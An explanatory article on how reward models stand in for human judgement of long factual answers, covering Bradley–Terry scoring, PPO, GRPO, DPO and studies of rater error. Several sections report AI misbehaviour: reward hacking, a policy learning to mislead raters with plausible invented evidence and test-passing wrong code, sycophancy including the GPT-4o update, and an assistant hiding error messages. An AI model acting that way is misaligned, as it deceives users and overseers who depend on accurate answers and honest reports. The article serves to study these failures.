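# Reward models as stand-ins for human judgement of factual and long answers

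## What a reward model is and how it stands in for human judgement

A reward model is a trained model that scores another model's answers in place of a human rater. Developers use reward models mostly to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but not yet good at answering questions, so developers train it further on some measure of how good its answers are. For an explanation, a piece of advice or a medical summary, the obvious measure is a careful reader's opinion, which a reward model estimates quickly and cheaply.

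A reward model's estimate of human judgement can be poor. The estimate is hardest to check when an answer is long, or when its correctness depends on facts the reader would have to look up, because then even a careful reader is unsure.

### Why developers replace the rater with a model

Much of the further training is reinforcement learning. The language model under training (the policy) writes an answer, receives a score for it, and shifts slightly towards answers that earn higher scores. This is repeated a great many times, and each repetition needs a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each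 and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A second network learned to predict those choices and supplied the reward everywhere else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the experiments took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, collecting about 65,000 comparisons that took thousands of hours to label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reinforcement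 learning used 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the answers.

Using a reward model in place of human raters saves a lot of time. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to each of 31,000 prompts and a rater spends two minutes on each answer. Rating them all would take more than 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time work for one person, and training would have to stop after every batch to wait for the ratings. Looking up the facts in a long answer would take far longer than two minutes.

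Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs of their contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were in the training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. A reward model therefore predicted a contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor would have. These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether the contractors were right. The reward models also learned from labels that put helpfulness to the user first, whereas OpenAI told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

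### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of absolute marks because people found them easier to give in some tasks, and the comparisons proved equally useful for learning. But reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and a comparison is not a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, bridges the gap. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

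$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Chess uses the difference between two players' Elo ratings in the same way to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

To fit the scores, developers take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts words, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the following loss over all the pairs:

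$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as large. The model learns its scores only from which answer in each pair was preferred, without being given target scores.

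The formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. It also implies that raters almost never err when that difference is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people make some mistakes however easy the comparison is, so they included a 10% chance that the rater chose at random. The standard reward-model loss for language models has no such term.

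### Scalar reward models and generative judges

A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer, with no written reasoning. The alternative is a generative judge, a language model that writes out a verdict or a score, often after some reasoning. Many generative judges now get special training, but a developer can also give a general-purpose model the question, the answers and some instructions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints an influential early set of such instructions. They tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Accuracy is one of six criteria, and the instructions give the judge no way to check it.

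The two kinds of model also tend to evaluate answers differently. A scalar reward model learns from comparisons but then scores each answer alone, which is called pointwise scoring. A generative judge can score pointwise or choose among answers shown together. Showing answers together can reveal a contradiction, such as two different dates for the same event, which may lead the judge to check the date more closely. However, comparing 16 answers in all possible pairs takes 120 verdicts, while pointwise scoring takes 16.

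### What developers do with the scores

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which was the usual algorithm for years. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a further network, the critic, estimates the expected score. PPO makes the words in the answer more likely if the score beats the estimate and less likely if it falls short. It also limits each step. With a limit of 20%, for instance, the algorithm stops rewarding increases in the probability of a word in a good answer once that word is 20% more probable than when the policy wrote it. In language-model training, developers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts far from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues say one reason for the penalty is to keep answers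 close to the kind used to train the reward model, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the method. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group:

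$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first two get −1 and the last two get +1. The algorithm then makes the last two more likely. If all four answers repeat the same false claim and the reward model deducts the same amount from each, subtracting the mean cancels the deduction, and training does nothing to discourage the claim.

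A second use is to build preference data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. If one wants the highest reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible policy $\pi$ gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Read backwards, this expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

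$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The rest can go into the loss given above, and the policy trains directly on the pairs. Human raters can label these pairs, but a developer can also sample several answers, score them with a reward model or a generative judge, and keep a high-scoring and a low-scoring one as a pair. DPO removes the reward model from the training loop, but this second method uses one to label the pairs.

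The third use, best-of-N selection, involves no training. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes that the expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques. In a variant called rejection sampling, developers generate multiple answers per prompt, usually 10 to 30 or more, and train the policy on the highest-scoring ones.

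All three uses favour answers that score well, whether or not a careful reader would value them. Any imperfect reward model therefore creates a risk of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward while the quality that the reward stands for stays flat or falls.

The problem is older than reward models. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how researchers in the 2010s trained translation and summarising systems to maximise word overlap with a reference text, and got sentences that scored well but were not fluent. The problem persisted with learned rewards. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries against an early version of their reward model, light optimisation improved the summaries but heavier optimisation made them worse. Eventually, the model's scores were inversely related to their labellers' preferences.

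### How practice had changed by 2026

Human preference labels were central to InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT, but in the September 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes training on human preferences as one component among several. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result by comparing the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running the code that the policy wrote. Language models have also replaced humans in much of the judging, largely because human labels are so expensive. Some developers now write a rubric for each prompt, a list of weighted criteria that a language model marks as met or not met.

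The labels used to train a reward model can come from another model instead of from people, as in *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's WebGPT project had collected some 20,000 human comparisons of web-based answers by 2021. Zhang and colleagues instead asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to label 33,000 pairs of answers, took the majority of three verdicts for each pair, and trained a scalar reward model on the result. The reward model therefore stands in for a generative judge, o3, which in turn stands in for people. People only checked a sample of 300 pairs, on which the majority view of three annotators who had majored in journalism matched o3's choice 81% of the time. That agreement was measured under fairly favourable conditions, because the prompts in all three tasks supplied the source material (web extracts, restaurant data or a news article), so neither o3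 nor the annotators needed outside facts to tell whether an answer had invented something.

### Long answers that depend on outside knowledge

An answer is knowledge-intensive when judging it takes information that is neither in the prompt nor reliably in the judge's memory. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a medical report, which a judge may have to check against the research literature, and a travel itinerary, which depends on current details of the destination. An answer is long-form when it runs to several paragraphs and makes many statements. There is no fixed threshold, but the test answers in *OPENREWARD* average about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). By the paper's count, answers in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, average 93.

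If a user asks how penicillin got from the laboratory to the pharmacy, a good answer of 500 or 600 words might contain about 40 claims, where a claim is one separately checkable statement extracted from a longer answer. For example, the answer might say that Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect in 1928, that Howard Florey's group in Oxford used penicillin to protect infected mice in 1940, and that the group's first patient, in 1941, was a policeman with a severe infection. It might also say that the policeman recovered, when he actually improved and then died after the supply ran out. If the other 39 claims are true, a rater who does not look this one up has no reason to doubt it, because it fits the story better than the truth does. If the rival answer also contains 40 claims, the rater's label reduces 80 claims, plus everything about style and organisation, to one choice between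 A and B.

The automatic checks that work for mathematics do not transfer easily to long factual answers. A sum has one right result, which a program can compare with an answer key, but two excellent accounts of penicillin may share only half their claims. Checking whether the whole answer is correct does not help much either. If a policy gets each claim right 98% of the time, independently, it will get all the claims right in a 40-claim answer only about 45% of the time. An all-or-nothing check would therefore reject most of these answers, and it could not distinguish a trivial slip from a dangerous one.

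Zhang and colleagues conclude that long-form answers require learned reward models because verifiable rewards cannot extend to them. This seems too strong as a claim about checking in general, since a program can split an answer into claims and search for evidence on each one. But a person or model still has to decide whether a retrieved passage supports a claim, and whether a wrong ending to the policeman's story matters more than leaving out how the drug reached mass production.

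## What raters and users reward in long factual answers

A reward model trained on human choices can learn only from what the raters noticed and cared about. With a long factual answer, that depends on how much time they had, how well they knew the subject, and whether they had evidence to check the answer against. OpenAI's WebGPT project was an early attempt to give raters that evidence.

### Giving raters the sources

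In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll through pages and quote extracts. It then wrote an answer of about a paragraph, using the extracts as references. Almost all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

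The references were mainly there to help the raters. Researching every claim independently would have been difficult and subjective, so raters only had to judge whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference. They read the first answer, rated the trustworthiness of its sources, and marked each claim for support and relevance. They did the same for the second answer, compared the two on unsupported information, coherence and a few other points, and then chose the more useful one overall. The instructions listed unsupported information first among the things to weigh in that choice.

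A comparison took about ten minutes, so the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons took more than 3,500 hours. Pairs of raters agreed 73% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT contractors did. The two projects used different questions, so the similar agreement rates prove little, but choosing between answers clearly wasn't routine even with the sources to hand.

Nakano and colleagues trained their reward model only on raters' final choice of which answer was better overall. For most of the project, raters could skip all the other ratings in 90% of comparisons. Training the reward model to predict some of those ratings as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. The claim-by-claim checking therefore affected the reward model only when it changed a rater's final choice.

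Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. The best system used best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picked one of 64 answers to each question. Raters preferred the picked answers to unselected answers from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less, with a preference rate of 58%. Raters also preferred the picked answers to answers people had written using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the references and hired new raters, who got much shorter instructions.

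All of these figures measure preference. Nakano and colleagues thought that WebGPT also invented fewer facts than GPT-3 in its long answers, but they did not test this directly because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. They also warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, whether or not those references represent the evidence fairly. For example, if an answer claims that the first penicillin patient recovered, and quotes a passage that describes his improvement but stops before reporting his death, a conscientious rater would mark the claim as supported.

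### What specialists notice

People who know the subject might notice what the references leave out. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, including biology, law and history. For each question, an expert spent 15 to 30 minutes choosing the better of two answers and writing a paragraph to explain the choice. Of the 140 pairs, 75 compared an answer from GPT-3 with a popular human answer from Reddit, and the other 65 compared a popular human answer with a less popular one.

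The experts preferred GPT-3's answers to the human ones about 62% of the time. The rate ranged from 24% in history, where the human answers were longest, to 90% in economics and law. Most fields had only ten such comparisons, so the differences between fields are rough estimates. In fields with more than one expert, Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Two experts picked the same answer about 80% of the time.

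Xu and colleagues do not blame the disagreements on carelessness. One expert might prefer the more complete answer and another the one that is easier to follow, and both can have good reasons. If so, more training or time would not remove the disagreement.

To see what drove the choices, they compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 written by WebGPT's raters. Factual accuracy came up in 36 of the experts' explanations and 20 of the raters'. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and six of the raters', who more often favoured answers for being concise or specific. One expert marked down an answer about blood clots because it implied that blood thinners break clots up, which they don't. A rater without medical knowledge could easily have missed this error. For both groups, however, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

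The comparison between the groups is suggestive at best, because they judged different questions, with answers from different models. The experts also wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention accuracy.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could predict the experts' choices. Picking the longer answer matched them 68% of the time, and two models trained on WebGPT's comparisons matched them 67% and 69% of the time. On pairs of WebGPT's own answers, picking the longer one matched the raters 57% of the time and the trained models 59% to 61%, well short of the 73% at which raters agreed with each other. The experts valued completeness, and a more complete answer is usually longer, which helps explain why length predicted their choices. But a model can evidently match expert choices fairly often without judging any facts, so a respectable agreement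 score is weak evidence that it can tell true claims from false ones.

Later researchers have asked experts to do more than choose between answers. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts in seven fields marked the faulty phrases and sentences in answers to 698 questions and explained what was wrong with each. Overall rankings of even longer texts seem unreliable. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five experts ranked AI-generated research reports, three at a time, by their own preferences. The paper gives their agreement as 55.0%, compared with the 50% that tossing a coin for each pair of reports would produce if there were no ties.

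### Confident wording and missed errors

Most preference labels come from people with less expertise and less time than Xu's specialists. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how many factual errors such people catch in news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

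Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misrepresenting information in the request. These estimates cover only the errors that crowdworkers noticed, and unnoticed errors presumably lowered ratings even less.

General impressions also affected the error checks. To test attention, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the researchers had instructed them to judge facts independently of the request.

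In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction to change the model's tone. One version told it to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. Another told it to be cautious and uncertain. New crowdworkers checked the outputs, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals, the share of outputs that each group marked as factually wrong was as follows:

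| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious outputs, which had the fewest by the researchers' count, and almost none in the assertive ones, although they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of outputs, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. This implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes, which left very little time to look anything up.

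The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for that. A more serious weakness is that the people who expected the effect also supplied the reference labels. The instruction also changed more than tone, because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer factual statements. Still, neither problem seems likely to explain why crowdworkers missed so much.

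Assertive outputs also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, although better answers may simply sound more assertive. Training on such ratings may make models sound surer than they should. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than other models whose outputs got similar ratings. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Training can also push models towards confident wording indirectly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a small model for long answers during training, and it became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

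### Approval that rises without correctness

If raters miss errors in persuasive answers, a policy could earn more approval by becoming persuasive instead of correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In their reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with PPO, using a reward model that had learned either from people's verdicts on such arguments or from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots.

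They also trained a model to write programs. They rewarded it when a program passed the two easiest of the available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

Wen and colleagues then showed people outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose in every setting while correctness barely moved:

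| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The wrong answers had become harder to recognise, even though the raters spent at least as long on the later outputs. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more plausible. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed every test the students wrote.

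The readers had three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They could look for a particular quotation but could not read the whole text. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that people with more time or ability might do better. The readers also judged only whether an output was correct, and more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

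In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) raise a bigger problem. They found from the code that neither reward model in the reading task saw the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. The policy saw only the start of the passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model had no passage to check it against, so the policy could raise its reward almost only by becoming more persuasive.

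Chandna and colleagues reran the setting based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning, and the full passage for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose during training from 49%, about what guessing would give, to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage again, the policy learned to do little better than guess, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. The original study's lead author told them that leaving out the passage had a precedent, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, such as several sources of information to weigh against each other.

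The criticism seems right, and it makes the study a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. But the human results still matter, because readers with the passage in front of them and money at stake approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. The flawed set-up is also less unusual than it sounds. A reward model that scores a long factual answer without looking anything up lacks the text that would settle whether the answer is right, although it may remember some of the facts from its training.

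*Machine Bullshit* (2025) estimated how much different kinds of misleading language harmed people's choices in a simulated marketplace after they consulted an AI assistant. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) did similar harm before RLHF, but paltering became more harmful afterwards. Checking claims one at a time can miss paltering, because every statement in a paltering answer can be true.

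### How often specialists miss an error

Preferences mix accuracy with style and completeness, so they cannot show how well experts judge facts alone. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested that skill separately, using research reports that AI agents write after searching the literature. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. Each specialist proposed six questions in an area where they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. They checked about 40 claims per report.

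A quarter of those claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these tests by planting errors in real sentences from the reports. The errors were of the kinds AI systems make, such as attributing a finding to the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. The rest of the tests were narrow claims that a cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They got 60.8% of the tests right.

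The 60.8% score shows that motivated specialists, working on their own topics, accepted or misjudged many planted errors. It does not estimate how accurate an expert's labels would be across an ordinary report, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the main test set contained planted errors, while only about 27% of the other claims in the reports lacked support. Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%.

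Huang and colleagues respond by treating the expert's label as open to revision. Each claim has a label and a written rationale. When an AI fact-checker disagrees with the label, it has to submit its own verdict with evidence. The expert, acting as auditor, compares the two rationales and changes the label if the new one is stronger. The researchers then score the fact-checker against the revised labels. They ran three rounds with increasingly capable fact-checkers, and the accuracy of the labels on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

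In the first round, the experts were initially wrong on 39% of the hidden claims. They corrected themselves on 22% of the claims after seeing a correct verdict from the fact-checker, and kept their wrong answer on about 6% despite a correct verdict. On 13% of the claims, the experts kept a correct answer when the fact-checker was wrong, and on 3% they gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong verdict. The fact-checker alone was right about 73% of the time, so the experts and fact-checker together did better than either did alone.

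On the remaining 11% of claims that mattered, the expert and the fact-checker had both been wrong, and the expert never arrived at the right answer. The method's main weakness is that a label changes only if someone challenges it with better evidence, so a shared error remains until a better fact-checker catches it. Challenging fewer labels also slows progress. When Huang and colleagues simulated auditing only a quarter of the disagreements, accuracy after three rounds reached 76.2%.

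Some of the improvement may have come simply from looking at the same claims again. The labels may also drift towards the habits of the fact-checkers that challenge them, and Huang and colleagues plan a fresh expert review whenever revisions exceed 5% of the labels. In total, experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims. The first round accounted for about two-thirds of the effort on the main test set, and later rounds took less effort as disagreements dwindled.

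Older collections of labelled claims may have similar problems. The best of the fact-checkers initially agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. After reviewing the disagreements, Huang and colleagues estimated the fact-checker's true accuracy at 94.7%, because many of the disputed labels were ambiguous or poorly matched to the evidence. But this review could only raise the estimate, since it left out any cases where the fact-checker and the label were both wrong in the same way.

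### What users vote for

Specialists are too scarce and expensive to supply most of the feedback developers collect. Ordinary users supply far more, and nobody asks them to check claims. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied which answers users prefer when chatbots can search the web. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a public site asked their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The researchers collected 12,652 votes. Only about a fifth of the questions were requests for a simple fact, and the rest were for things like analysis, recommendations or explanations.

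Miroyan and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to see which features went with winning. In their version, the probability of a vote also depends on differences between the two answers in features such as length and number of citations. A positive coefficient means that the answer with more of that feature tended to win. Length had a coefficient of 0.334 and the number of citations 0.209. The coefficient for length was less than half as large on questions that asked for a simple fact, where users presumably don't want a long answer.

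For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims and checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for citations that were irrelevant to them. A one-unit difference in either feature, on the study's normalised scale, corresponds to about a 57% chance of winning under the logistic function. Users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

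Nakano and colleagues had already worried that WebGPT's citations would make its answers look more authoritative and lead people to rely on them too much. Their raters were at least paid to read the sources, while people voting on a website have little reason to open an answer's links.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that the study is correlational. A model that cites more pages may also have searched more widely and written a better answer, and users could be voting for the better answer rather than the citations. The check on citations covered a small part of the data and relied on a language model to read each page. When three experts judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, so the votes were not random. Miroyan and colleagues also point out that only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted from it. This is a good reason to trust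 a user's vote on whether an answer was helpful, but not on whether a cited page supports a claim.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback can also go straight into training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that it had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

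OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, in early May. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

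Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (tests without real users), which did not catch the problem. It also ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and the results were good. Some of the expert testers felt that the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report in an AI newsletter, but their instructions covered tone and style, not sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the A/B results and released the update.

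Those results were a weak safeguard. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will do better on tests that measure exactly that. The testers' unease was the only warning based on a different kind of judgement, and the company had no figures to support it against the favourable results.

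OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It released several changes together, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal. The complaints were about flattery, which is easier for users to notice than a false claim in a long answer.

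## Why a model trained on such judgements can learn the wrong thing

Raters' random mistakes average out over enough comparisons. If some raters pick answers at random, the better answer still wins more than half the time, so the reward model ranks the answers correctly and only underestimates the gap between them. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that standard training does not remove mistakes that lean in one direction.

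### Errors that more data cannot remove

Suppose a rater compares two answers, one of which contains a false claim. The rater notices the claim 20% of the time and then picks the sound answer. Otherwise, the rater picks the more polished answer 70% of the time. If the false answer is the polished one, the share of comparisons that the sound answer wins is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44$$

If raters prefer the true answer to the false one in 44% of comparisons, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the true answer, so the fitted gap is $\ln(0.44/0.56) \approx -0.24$. More comparisons of the same kind make this estimate more precise but don't correct it. After 100 comparisons, 44% is hard to tell from an even split, but after 10,000 the margin of error is about one percentage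 point.

When the sound answer is also the polished one, it wins 76% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.15. A reward model that added points for truth and polish would fit both cases by giving 0.46 for truth and 0.70 for polish, so it would reward truth less than polish.

The sign is correct only when the rater catches more than about 29% of false claims. More generally, if raters who miss the error choose the polished answer with probability $q$, the threshold is $1 - 1/(2q)$, which is 17% for $q = 0.6$ and 44% for $q = 0.9$. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study caught very few of the errors in assertive outputs, so they would probably fall below all of these thresholds.

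Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved more generally that when raters see only part of what happened, training favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to them, even with infinitely many comparisons. The rater forms a belief about the hidden part and prefers whatever seems better under that belief. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. The proof assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to their own estimates of quality, and that what happened fully determines what they see. The result seems to carry over to factual answers, where the hidden part is whatever the rater has not looked up, though Lang and colleagues did not test it on long answers.

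Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward model learns a bias towards agreeing with the user. They considered pairs of answers in which one endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it. If a Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' preferences, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring the endorsing answer are positive. A strong preference for correction in a few pairs can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement in most of them. For example, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

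Shapira and colleagues tested how common the bias is, using factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The questions came from benchmarks such as TriviaQA, which ask for single facts, so the figure may not hold for long answers.

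Both proofs assume unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that when Bradley–Terry cannot represent the preferences, the learned reward also depends on which pairs the developer sampled. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) found that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the worst case, but that under further assumptions the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. If those assumptions hold, a better account of how raters err should yield a better reward.

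### One score for forty claims

In an answer with 40 claims, the reward model also has to work out which claim the label was about. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, while identifying one claim in 40 takes $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits. Even with a perfect rater, that would take at least six comparisons, with the claims mixed differently each time. The reward model therefore has to rely on patterns across many examples. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if most winning answers are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant.

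A similar problem arises when the policy learns from the score. *SCAR* (2025) explains that the reward usually arrives only after the whole text, which makes it hard to tell which words contributed to it. This is the credit assignment problem. If an answer with 39 true claims and one false one scores above its group's average, GRPO makes the false claim more likely along with the true ones.

Averaging over many answers can correct this, but slowly. Suppose the false claim lowers an answer's score by 1 point, and other differences between answers give their scores a standard deviation of 3. Training then needs about 70 answers with the claim and 70 without it for the penalty to reach two standard errors. If the reward model does not detect that the claim is false, there is no penalty, and more answers will not help.

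Some researchers have tried to divide the score among the words. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) reviews several methods for doing this. Some use the reward model's attention weights, which may not reflect what caused the score. Others use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff, which can be sensitive to noise in the score. Neither approach adds knowledge, so if the reward model gives the story of the first penicillin patient the same score whether he recovers or dies, dividing up that score cannot show which ending is false.

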